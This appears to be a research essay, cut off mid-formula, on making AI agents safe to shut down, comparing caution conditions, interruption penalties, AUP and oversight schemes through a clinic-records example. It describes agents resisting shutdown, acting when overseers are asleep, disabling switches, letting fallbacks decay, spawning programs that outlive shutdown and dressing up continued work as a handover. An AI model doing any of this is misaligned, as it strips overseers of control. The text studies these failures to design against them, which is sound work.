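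Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but it does depend on how shutdown is defined, and so does caution. Carey and Everitt observe that switching off an agent that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents might achieve nothing. They write that an agent shutting down would ideally also return control to the user responsibly. Counting the six-week handover in case A as part of shutdown would bring the agent closer to meeting the minimum, but only if the clinic could trust the agent for that long.

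### Testing the condition on the clinic

With zero set at V_never, which is 100 for the clinic, an agent is cautious exactly when its fallback loss is zero or less.

| Case | V_off | V_off − V_never | Cautious? | Shutdown cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerks gone, records unreadable | 60 | −40 | No | 70 |
| B: clerks and records kept | 98 | −2 | No | 32 |
| C: clerks taught | 120 | 20 | Yes | 10 |
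| D: very large benefit, fallback intact | 100 | 0 | Yes | 400 |

The condition gives the right answer for A, and it protects people in C and D if something goes wrong. For example, after the leak of patient files, people have 120 in C and 450 in D. Both are above 100, as the proof guarantees.

B fails because the clerks are slightly out of practice. That seems too strict, since almost any useful agent will leave people a little out of practice at the work it takes over. If the designer set zero at 95 instead, B would pass, but the guarantee would be weaker, because people could end up at 95 on average. If zero were set at 50, even A would pass. Carey and Everitt leave this choice to whoever applies the condition, and a careless choice would make the condition worthless.

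Caution also puts no limit on the shutdown cost, so D passes despite a cost of 400. It doesn't prevent an agent from using up its margin either. In C, the agent could take over more and more of the work until the clerks forgot everything it had taught them. V_off would fall from 120 to 100 and the shutdown cost would rise from 10 to 30, but the agent would pass throughout.

### Good situations can offset bad ones

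Caution only requires V_off to be high enough on average. Suppose the agent keeps a backup of the clinic's records that has a 90% chance of being usable. V_off is 110 if the backup is usable and 20 if it isn't. The average is 101, so the agent passes. Now suppose the backup turns out to be unusable and a fault in the agent lowers V_on to 30. A vigilant overseer will keep the agent running, because 30 is more than 20, and people will be far worse off than if the clinic had never bought the agent.

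An agent could exploit this by maintaining an excellent fallback while it is working well and nobody wants to remove it, and letting the fallback decay in the rare situations where the overseer would otherwise shut it down. The good situations would keep the average above the minimum.

Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any dislike of risk, which helps somewhat. For example, if utility is ln(V_off / V_never), the unreliable backup averages 0.9 × ln 1.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about −0.08, and the agent fails. But if a usable backup left people at 120 instead of 110, the average would be just above zero and the agent would pass again, even though an unusable backup would still leave people at 20.

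A stricter condition would require

E[U_{S=0} | what the human knows] ≥ 0

in every situation the human might face. The same proof then works for each situation separately, so people can expect an acceptable outcome in all of them and not only on average. The agent with the unreliable backup would fail if the overseer could find out that the backup was unusable.

This version could also fail an agent for bad luck. A flood that ruins half the clinic would push V_off below 100 whatever the agent had done. To avoid this, the designer could compare V_off with V_never in the same situation, since the flood would have damaged a clinic without the agent too. But the designer would then have to estimate V_never for each situation, including rare ones with little evidence of how a clinic without the agent would have coped.

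## Plans that can be stopped halfway without harm

A shutdown can hurt people because they have come to depend on the agent over months or years, like the clinic whose clerks have left. It can also hurt people because it comes in the middle of a job, such as after the agent has deleted the old records but before the new ones are usable. This second kind of harm can occur on an agent's first day, and the risk usually ends when the job is finished. The agent can often avoid it by doing the same work in a different order.

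### Aborting a plan and switching off the agent

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) imagines asking an AI to paint a car pink. The AI builds tiny machines that copy themselves and do the painting. A shutdown button would stop the AI, but the machines it had already made might carry on. Yudkowsky calls a plan *abortable* if the AI can readily stop it with very low net impact on the world, counting both the part already carried out and the abort itself. To make the painting plan abortable, the AI would build the machines so that an "abort" instruction, given at any time, makes all of them quietly self-destruct, including the copies.

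Switching an agent off ends its activity, but an agent told to abort has more work to do. *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (2024) similarly distinguishes dropping a task, which involves no clean-up, from aborting it, which requires a plan for handling the command. For example, a robot that drops its task while frying an egg leaves the hob on.

Alexander Turner, who led the development of attainable utility preservation, once listed properties that a good impact measure should have. One was being *shutdown-safe*, which means penalizing any plan that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. Turner's example was an agent juggling bombs. If the agent juggles well enough, nothing explodes, so a measure based only on the completed plan would assign it almost no impact. Turner included this requirement because people may want to shut the agent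 down before it finishes, and because a plan that is safe only when complete can also go wrong if a single step fails. Turner later stopped endorsing the list as a way of grading impact measures, but these two reasons don't depend on the rest of the list.

Some good plans pass through a dangerous stage. If an agent builds a nuclear reactor and then adds the safety features, a shutdown-safe measure penalizes it heavily, even though the finished reactor is the same as if the safety features had come first. The order matters a great deal if the overseer might stop the work at any point, though critics of Turner's proposal found the penalty odd.

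### Penalizing each step

A penalty of this kind needs a number for each step of a plan. Let V_off(k) be the fallback value if the agent stops for good just after step k. The loss at that step is then

L_k = max(0, V_never − V_off(k)),

which is the fallback loss at that moment, or zero if the fallback loss is negative. The designer can penalize the largest L_k in the plan or the average.

Suppose the clinic asks an agent to move its patient records to a new database. In the *copy* plan, the agent sets up the database, copies the records, checks the copies, then switches the clerks to the new database and deletes the originals. In the *convert* plan, it sets up the database, locks the old one, moves the records one by one, deleting each original as it goes, and then builds the index that clerks need to find records. V_never is 100, and once finished, either plan leaves the clinic at 110 even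 without the agent.

| Agent stops after | Copy: V_off | Copy: loss | Convert: V_off | Convert: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 98 | 2 | 96 | 4 |
| Step 3 | 98 | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Step 4 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Worst step | | 2 | | 60 |
| Average | | 1 | | 16 |

Converting is faster, so it earns a task reward of 20, compared with 15 for copying. Without a penalty, the agent converts. With a penalty weight λ of 1, copying scores higher under either rule. If the penalty uses the worst step, copying scores 13 and converting scores −40. If it uses the average, copying scores 14 and converting scores 4.

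An agent can lower its average loss by adding harmless steps. With 60 extra steps in which nothing is at risk, the average loss from converting falls from 16 to 1, and the agent converts after all. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them prevents this, but penalizes any long job heavily.

Padding a plan doesn't affect its worst step, but once the plan includes a loss of 60, a penalty on the worst step is the same whether the agent leaves the records unreadable for a minute or a week. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a similar fault in an existing impact measure. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The measure penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or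 not it then closes the door. A penalty on the worst step also gives the agent no reason to close the door, while a penalty on the average or total does.

Both rules depend on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent treated steps 3 and 4 of the convert plan as one step, the table would no longer show the loss of 60, although the records would be just as unreadable partway through. The designer should therefore measure the loss at fixed intervals, such as every minute. The agent could also start a separate program that does steps 3 and 4. Stopping the agent would then do no harm, but only because the program would keep running. In Carey and Everitt's model, shutdown also covers any agents that the agent has created, so the designer has to calculate V_off(k) as if the program stops too.

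Finally, someone has to predict what happens after the agent stops. Impact measures often do this with an *inaction rollout*, a simulation in which the agent takes no further action. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that the simulation has to run long enough to show delayed effects. For example, a missing allergy record may harm nobody until the patient's next visit, months later.

### Why the weights should not follow the chance of shutdown

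The average gives every step the same weight, although the overseer may be far more likely to intervene at some steps than at others. It might seem better to weight each loss by its probability, so that the penalty equals the expected loss:

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄,

where p_k is the chance that the overseer stops the agent just after step k.

But the agent can influence those chances. Suppose the clinic's owner would intervene only after step 3, and the chance of this is 20% during the day. The expected loss from converting is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so with λ at 1 converting scores 8, while copying scores 14.6. At night, when the owner is asleep, the chance is only 1%. The expected loss from converting drops to 0.6 and its score rises to 19.4, so the agent converts the records at night. It could get the same result by reassuring the owner or disabling the switch, so a penalty meant to make shutdown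 harmless would give the agent a reason to prevent it.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes the same problem for an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximizes the average will resist.

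Thornley's remedy is an agent that ignores how likely each shutdown time is. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If shutdown comes late, allowing it gives three and resisting gives two. The agent adds the cases without weighting them by probability, getting four for allowing and two for resisting, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls the general rule *Neutrality+* and proves that it follows from several simpler conditions, mainly that the agent has no preference between being shut down sooner and later. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) have trained agents in simple grid-based games to reach near-maximum scores for both this neutrality and collecting coins.

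The same remedy works for an interruption penalty. The designer replaces each p_k with a fixed weight w_k that the agent's actions cannot affect. The plain average does this by setting every weight to a quarter, and the penalty for converting is then 16 at any hour of the day.

Neutrality+ can't replace the penalty, though. An agent that cares only about paperclips could satisfy Neutrality+ and still leave molten metal in an unattended furnace when it shut down, because its objective doesn't include people's losses. Fixed weights also give the agent no reason to protect the overseer's ability to stop it. Thornley describes a neutral agent that builds a factory on top of its only off switch because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends providing several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

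Carey and Everitt analyse an older method with fixed weights, *causal indifference*. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)],

where R^N is its task reward if the human tells it to carry on and R^S is its reward if the human tells it to shut down. The agent has to prepare for both instructions, but gains nothing by making either of them more likely. This improves on utility indifference, which doesn't make the agent prepare for shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's version, R^S only penalizes the agent for failing to shut down. Their guarantee therefore has to assume that the resulting policy is also cautious. Subtracting the loss L_k from R^S would give the agent its own reason to stop safely.

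Fixed weights also make the agent ignore useful warnings. If the owner is walking towards the switch, the agent should put off deleting anything, but with fixed weights the penalty for step 3 is the same as on any other day. Ideally, the weights would respond to signs of a coming shutdown without giving the agent a reason to influence those signs. That is difficult because the owner may be walking to the switch in response to something the agent did.

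### Jobs with a dangerous middle

The clinic's agent could avoid the danger by copying the records first. A surgeon can't avoid it, because every operation includes a period when stopping would be worse than never having started. Suppose an operation would raise a patient's welfare from 50 to 90, but stopping halfway would leave it at 0. With λ at 1, a penalty based on the worst step would be 50, which exceeds the gain of 40, so the agent would refuse to operate, however reliable it is. If half the steps carry that risk, a penalty based on the average loss would be only 25, and the agent would operate. A penalty weight that works for moving records may therefore be wrong for surgery.

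An agent that runs a power grid never reaches a final step after which it can safely stop, and an agent driving on a motorway has the same problem until the journey ends. Lindner and colleagues note that a car whose driving agent does nothing is likely to crash, and they call the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem. They discuss replacing "do nothing" with a policy that experts know to be safe, although writing one takes time and isn't always feasible. For a car, this could mean pulling over and stopping.

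### Handing control back

Shutdown can also include an orderly exit in which the agent returns control responsibly, as Carey and Everitt recommend. Before shutting down, the surgical agent would close the wound or pass the instruments to a human surgeon, and the grid agent would transfer control to the operators.

Developers have begun to describe what such an exit involves. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that automatically generates safety tests for agents, sets out a safe response to an interruption, in which the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels the work in its queue, saves its current position, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to resume. *Distributional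 AGI Safety* (2025) adds that the people in charge need to keep track of every process the agent has started or delegated to other agents. It also calls for a safe way to resume work if the interruption was a mistake, which would make a false alarm less disruptive.

But, like the clinic's six-week handover, such an exit needs the agent's cooperation. From step 3 of the convert plan, the obvious exit is to finish step 4 and build the index. If the penalty assumes that the agent will do this, the loss of 60 disappears and converting looks as safe as copying, even if the owner no longer trusts the agent with the records. An agent that does not intend to stop could also describe the rest of its task as a handover. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* counts an agent as unsafe if it acknowledges an interruption and then carries on working, so an agent that built the index after being interrupted could fail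 that test even if it meant well.

An agent's cooperation with shutdown may also be least certain while its task is unfinished. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into shutdown tests, cites a paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that found, according to its title, that incomplete tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown.

A handover also takes time, during which a faulty agent can do more damage. For example, the clinic's agent might be leaking files, with each extra hour leaving people 10 worse off. An exit from step 3 that would leave them at 100 without the leak is then better than an immediate stop only if it takes less than six hours. A power grid can fail much faster than that, and in surgery even a short delay may be too long.

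A handover is more dependable if it doesn't rely on the agent that people are trying to stop. In Yudkowsky's example, the self-destruct mechanism is already inside the painting machines when the abort instruction comes. A hospital could keep a human surgeon in the operating theatre, and a grid company could keep trained operators and a separate control system ready to take over. These arrangements raise V_off(k) itself, because they work even if the agent stops without warning. The penalty should therefore give credit only for exits that people or other systems can carry out without the agent. The agent then has a reason to set up such an exit before it starts the dangerous part of the job.

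## Attainable utility preservation

Caution and the interruption penalty both depend on an estimate of how people would fare if the agent stopped. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoids that estimate by tracking the agent's own ability to pursue other goals, which the agent can learn by trial and error. But an action can leave the agent's abilities almost unchanged and still ruin what people could do without the agent, so AUP needs an addition before it can protect the fallback value V_off.

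### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, expect designers to get the reward function wrong, notice the mistake and correct it. A factory robot with a faulty reward might go to the wrong place, which does little harm, or it might break an expensive machine, which correcting the reward later can't undo. Breaking the machine interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers intended. So an agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to achieve the right one too, without knowing what it is.

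To use AUP, the designer supplies the task reward R, an action ∅ that means doing nothing, and a set of *auxiliary* reward functions R₁, …, R_n. For each auxiliary goal, Q_i(s, a) is the discounted total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did whatever best served that goal. The agent keeps track of how well it could achieve these goals but doesn't pursue them.

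The penalty for an action adds up how far the action moves each of these values, up or down, compared with doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Doubling all the numbers in a reward function would double its Q-values without changing the goal, so the penalty needs a unit. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, the designer can use the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

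SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

Another option is to use the penalty for some mild action as the unit. The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the penalty weight λ as the designer's view of how wrong R might be.

The agent can learn all the Q-values while it acts. After each step from state s to state s′, it moves its estimate of Q_i(s, a) part of the way towards R_i(s, a) + γ max Q_i(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. It updates its Q-values for R_AUP in the same way. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates converge under standard conditions.

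### A worked example with two goals

Suppose the clinic's server is full and the agent has to free some space. It can delete the archive of old X-rays, for a task reward of 1, or compress it, for a task reward of 0.8. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each day staff can open the archive, and the other gives a reward of 1 for each day the server has free space. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 every day forever has a discounted value of 10.

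If the agent does nothing today, it could still keep the archive open forever, which is worth 10, or free some space tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Compressing the archive closes it today, but the agent could unpack it tomorrow, whereas deleting it is permanent.

| Action | Q, archive open | Q, space free | Penalty | Penalty ÷ 19 | Task reward | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
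| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress | 9 | 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Delete | 0 | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.42 |

If only today's score counts, the agent deletes the archive when λ is below about 0.42, compresses it when λ is between 0.42 and 7.6, and does nothing when λ is higher.

Both actions receive a penalty of 1 for making free space available a day sooner, even though that isn't damage. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects someone to shut it down is about to lose its ability to pursue any goal. Escaping the shutdown raises all of its Q-values compared with doing nothing, so if only losses were penalized, it could escape without a penalty.

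### The 2019 gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids of squares. In four of them, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and in Offset it earned 1 for rescuing a vase. Each grid also offered a side effect that the agent's reward ignored:

- *Options*: pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out.
- *Damage*: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
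- *Correction*: disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps.
- *Offset*: putting the vase back on the conveyor belt after rescuing it, so that it breaks after all.
- *Interference*: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agents had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, and λ was 0.67. Full AUP used a perfect model of the grid to look nine steps ahead, and compared acting now with doing nothing from now on. Other versions each changed one part of this design. The model-free version looked only one step ahead. The starting-state version compared the agent's abilities with its abilities at the start, and the inaction version compared them with the abilities it would have had if it had never acted. The decrease version penalized only losses of ability. Turner and colleagues also tested relative reachability and a standard agent with no penalty.

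| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Decrease AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
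| Standard agent | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

These failures show how much the agent's behavior depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, a moving pallet counts as a change even though the agent didn't cause it, so the agent stops the pallet. When the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the vase breaks in the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays whole. It therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

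Random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the Options environment. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. The agent needed a moderate λ because reaching the goal square ends the run, which reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, and the agent's score is 1 − λ, so it never finishes the task if λ is above 1. Critics object more broadly that a strict enough AUP agent can do nothing useful.

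### Why one step is too short for the off switch

The model-free version failed Correction because it compared outcomes after only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing on step 1, it can still disable the switch on step 2 and stay on forever. Doing nothing on step 1 therefore barely reduces its ability to stay on, so disabling the switch at once counts as only a tiny change.

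Turner and colleagues give the two Q-values as 1/(1 − γ) for disabling the switch and γ/(1 − γ) for doing nothing, a difference of 1. By their definition of the goal, the difference should be 0, because an agent that disables the switch on step 2 is never off. In the experiments γ was 0.996, so their formulas would give 250 and 249. After scaling, a λ of 0.67 would subtract less than 0.003 from the agent's score, while reaching the goal square adds 1. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

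Full AUP fixes this by comparing two longer inaction rollouts. In the first, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, while in the second it does nothing throughout. The agent is still on at the end of the first rollout and off at the end of the second, so its ability to stay on is 250 in the first and 0 in the second. This raises the penalty from 1 to 250, and full AUP passed the test.

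### Larger environments

A gridworld of this kind has only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a test environment with billions of states, and judged that AUP needed further research before it could work in environments that large and changeable. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. In doing so, it can easily destroy fragile patterns of green cells, which do not affect its reward.

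Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got AUP to work there with a single auxiliary goal. Random goals over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn, so they trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps to supply the views, spent a million steps learning the auxiliary Q-values, and then trained on the task, usually for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

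The researchers compared AUP with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, which they trained on the task reward alone. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
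| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty on every change from the initial state prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks, but earned less reward. In the task with random cells, it usually earned none. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the AUP agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. AUP worked less well with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. The agents could still do damage while learning.

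These results are good evidence that AUP can reduce side effects in a complicated environment, but they provide no evidence about shutdown cost, because nobody in SafeLife has to manage without the agent once it is gone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to prevent agents from seeking power.

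### Records that only the agent can read

Suppose the clinic's agent converts all the patient records to a format that only it can read. The clerks still work there, and nobody is considering removing the agent. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each day staff can get answers about patients' allergies, and another gives 1 for each day the bills go out. The conversion slows the agent down for part of a day, so each Q-value drops from 10 to 9.9. The penalty is 0.2, or 0.01 after scaling. But V_off falls from 98 to, say, 65, because the clerks could no longer look anything up if the agent were gone.

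The designer could add a goal that pays for records in the old format, but this would hardly help, because the agent could convert the records back tomorrow. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a general result of this kind. If the agent can certainly get from one state to another in k₁ steps and back again in k₂, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the best total it can attain differs between the two states by at most

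(1 − γ^max(k₁, k₂)) / (1 − γ).

If the conversion takes a day in each direction, this limit is 1 for every goal, whereas losing a goal entirely could count for 10. This leniency is useful in SafeLife because it lets the agent move a crate and put it back later. At the clinic, it hides the damage, because only the agent can undo the conversion and the agent won't be there after a shutdown.

Even an auxiliary goal about what happens after shutdown would not be enough, because its Q-value assumes that the agent will do whatever best serves that goal. If the goal were for clerks to have readable records once the agent was off, the agent could still achieve it after the conversion by changing the records back before shutting down, so this Q-value would barely change either.

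AUP does protect the owner in one related case. The hotel agent was about to be replaced when it deleted the old booking records. If its rollouts include the owner's decision, taking bookings as usual leads to a shutdown within the week, and deleting the records doesn't. All of its auxiliary Q-values would be zero in the first simulation and high in the second, just as if it had disabled an off switch. But this works only if the agent expects a shutdown before the rollout ends. The clinic's agent could convert the records years before anyone considers removing it, when it would keep running normally in both simulations.

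The gap comes from the situation AUP was designed for. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli imagine designers who correct the reward function and give the new version to the same agent, which then pursues it. The agent's ability to do the job matters in that case, but if the correction is to remove the agent, people's ability to do the job matters instead.

### Adding goals that people pursue alone

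A designer can close much of this gap by adding auxiliary goals whose values start from a shutdown. Let W_j(s) be how well people would do at goal j if someone switched the agent off in state s and they carried on without it. If s_a is the state after the agent takes action a, and s_∅ is the state after it does nothing, the extra penalty is

Σ_j max(0, W_j(s_∅) − W_j(s_a)) / Σ_j W_j(s_∅).

This version penalizes only losses, because there is no reason to discourage an agent from raising W_j, for example by teaching the clerks better ways of working. AUP's ordinary penalty on gains still discourages the agent from disabling its off switch.

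For the conversion, the numbers might look like this:

| Goal | Agent could attain: do nothing | Agent could attain: convert | People alone: do nothing | People alone: convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about allergies | 10 | 9.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Send out the bills | 10 | 9.9 | 8 | 4 |
| Scaled penalty | | 0.01 | | 12/17 = 0.71 |

Suppose the conversion earns a task reward of 0.3 and λ is 1. Converting scores 0.29 under ordinary AUP, so the agent does it, but −0.42 with the extra penalty, so the agent leaves the records alone. The agent could also convert the records and keep an up-to-date copy in the old format. People working without the agent would then do as well as before, and the plan would score 0.29 minus whatever the copying takes off the score. In case D, where the agent does enormous good and the clinic could return to its old ways at any time, the extra penalty is zero.

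The penalty compares acting with doing nothing *from now on*, so it misses losses that have already happened. If the clerks have already left, doing nothing today won't bring them back, so the agent isn't penalized for their absence. To penalize the whole fallback loss, the designer would have to compare W_j with its value in a clinic that never had the agent.

The repair also needs a model of how people work unaided. An AUP agent can learn its own Q-values from experience, but it can't observe people coping without it, because it is off whenever they do. The data would have to come from outages, practice shutdowns or the time before the agent was deployed. Overestimating or underestimating people's abilities can hide damage. The model will show no loss from the conversion if the clerks in it can decipher any format, or if they were helpless even before the conversion and so had nothing to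 lose.

Someone also has to choose the goals. Random goals worked in the gridworlds because one agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together, but nobody appears to have tested whether this is true of people working without an agent. A random goal might depend on how the server arranges its files and have nothing to do with whether a nurse can look up a patient's allergies. Choosing the goals by hand is safer, but it requires some of the knowledge about human values that AUP was meant to do without. A clinic could probably list the ten things it must be able to do on the day after a shutdown, but the penalty would not protect anything missing from the list.

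### AUP as one of five ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi describes an agent that proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it or switch the agent off. It has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
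3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a version of the AUP penalty for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in.
5. *Task reward*: a number between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅ and α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅,

where c is the smallest impact penalty, written as a negative number, that any action can incur. With B = 1 and c = −0.1, for instance, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 would do. The most the agent can gain on its task is then 2, by going from −1 to 1, while even the smallest impact penalty costs 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. No task reward can make up for it.

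For the impact penalty, let b be the agent's current beliefs about the state of the world, and b′ the beliefs it expects to have after its action and the human's reply. Each auxiliary function u_i gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average change in expected score:

(1/k) Σ_i |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|.

The switch-access term uses the same formula with a single function, which is 1 if the human's shutdown order would work and 0 if it wouldn't. An action that lowers the chance of a working switch from 0.99 to 0.90 therefore receives a penalty of 0.09 before weighting.

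These functions score the state itself, whereas Turner's Q-values score what the agent could go on to achieve. This could help at the clinic, because a function that is 1 when the clerks can read the records would drop to 0 after the conversion, even though the agent could reverse it. But Nayebi's proofs don't require such a function. The paper's examples are a working switch and an intact power supply, and the conversion affects neither. With only those two functions, the agent could wait for approval, truthfully describe the new format as faster, convert the records and score perfectly on all four safety objectives.

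A counterexample in the paper shows how much Nayebi's single-round guarantee of net benefit depends on assuming caution. In it, the agent's action is worth −2 to people, shutdown is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything. People end up with −2 even though the agent is fully corrigible. A vigilant human would do better by switching the agent off, but the result would still be −1.

A longer interaction gives the agent time to make shutdown worse, so the proof for many rounds would need to rule that out. The theorem assumes caution only for the agent's starting state. It also assumes that g, the lowest expected utility in any round where the agent has kept to its safety objectives, is at least 0. Nayebi attributes this to human vigilance, but if the agent has lowered the value of shutdown to −3, even a vigilant human may do no better than −3. Assuming that g is at least 0 therefore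 amounts to assuming caution in every later round.

Nayebi notes that the many-round guarantee is vacuous unless g is at least B. No round can be worth more than B, so every safe round would have to be worth the maximum. The permitted error is then zero, which leaves no room for mistakes in what the agent has learned or planned.

The many-round model also has a meter for gradual loss of control, which each action raises by an amount the designer sets. The designer could set a large amount for converting the records, but only after realizing that the conversion was dangerous.

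A more general solution would include the value of shutdown, or the goals that people pursue alone, among the functions u_i. An agent that kept its impact penalty at zero would then keep the value of shutdown where it started, and caution in the first round would carry over to all the others. But because low impact outranks the task and the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent would refuse to do any work that left the clerks slightly out of practice or to teach them anything.

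### Language-model agents

The Q-values in AUP are hard to compute for an agent built on a large language model, because such an agent can write almost anything and use many tools. Nayebi suggests measuring impact by how much an action changes the model's internal representation of the situation, but expects that agents working for hours with tools will need much richer training data.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of automated overseers, which can be smaller language models. Each overseer q_i scores every action the agent is considering, including a safe default a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty keeps AUP's form:

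Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

The agent picks the action with the highest utility minus λΔ. Overman and Bayati also adjust λ while the agent works. The designer chooses a target α for the average harm per step, and after each step λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed on that step, from 0 to 1, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α and η both at 0.1, a step with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps undo the increase. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm settles at or below the target if the default action is always harmless and the overseers never give another action exactly the same scores as the default.

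One of their tests uses MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each, the averages were:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |
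| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent avoided about two fifths of the violations and lost no reward. In a test on software tasks, where weaker models reviewed a stronger model's code, the rate of bad outcomes also stayed close to the target, but the agent solved fewer tasks than it did without oversight.

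An overseer in this scheme can score anything, so a designer could add one that estimates, after each action, how well people would cope if someone switched the agent off. This would roughly approximate the goals that people pursue alone, using a language model's judgement instead of a detailed model of the clinic. The score should change sharply when the agent converts the records.

However, the automatic adjustment of λ would work against it. Unreadable records do no visible harm while the agent is running, so each step would count as harmless, λ would fall, and the agent would gradually give its overseers less weight. Overman and Bayati allow for harm that is discovered late, but their limit on the average harm then grows with the delay. If the damage appears only when the clinic removes the agent, the delay is as long as the agent's whole time in service, and the limit is at least 1,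 which any agent meets. The designer would have to set this overseer's weight by hand, or hold practice shutdowns often enough for the loss to appear while λ can still adjust.

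## Relative reachability and penalties based on future tasks

AUP measures how well an agent could pursue other goals, while *relative reachability* measures which states of the world can still be reached, and how quickly. An agent may be able to reach a state that people could not reach without it, so a reachability penalty protects people from a costly shutdown only if it measures what people can reach without the agent.

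### Measuring what is within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N],

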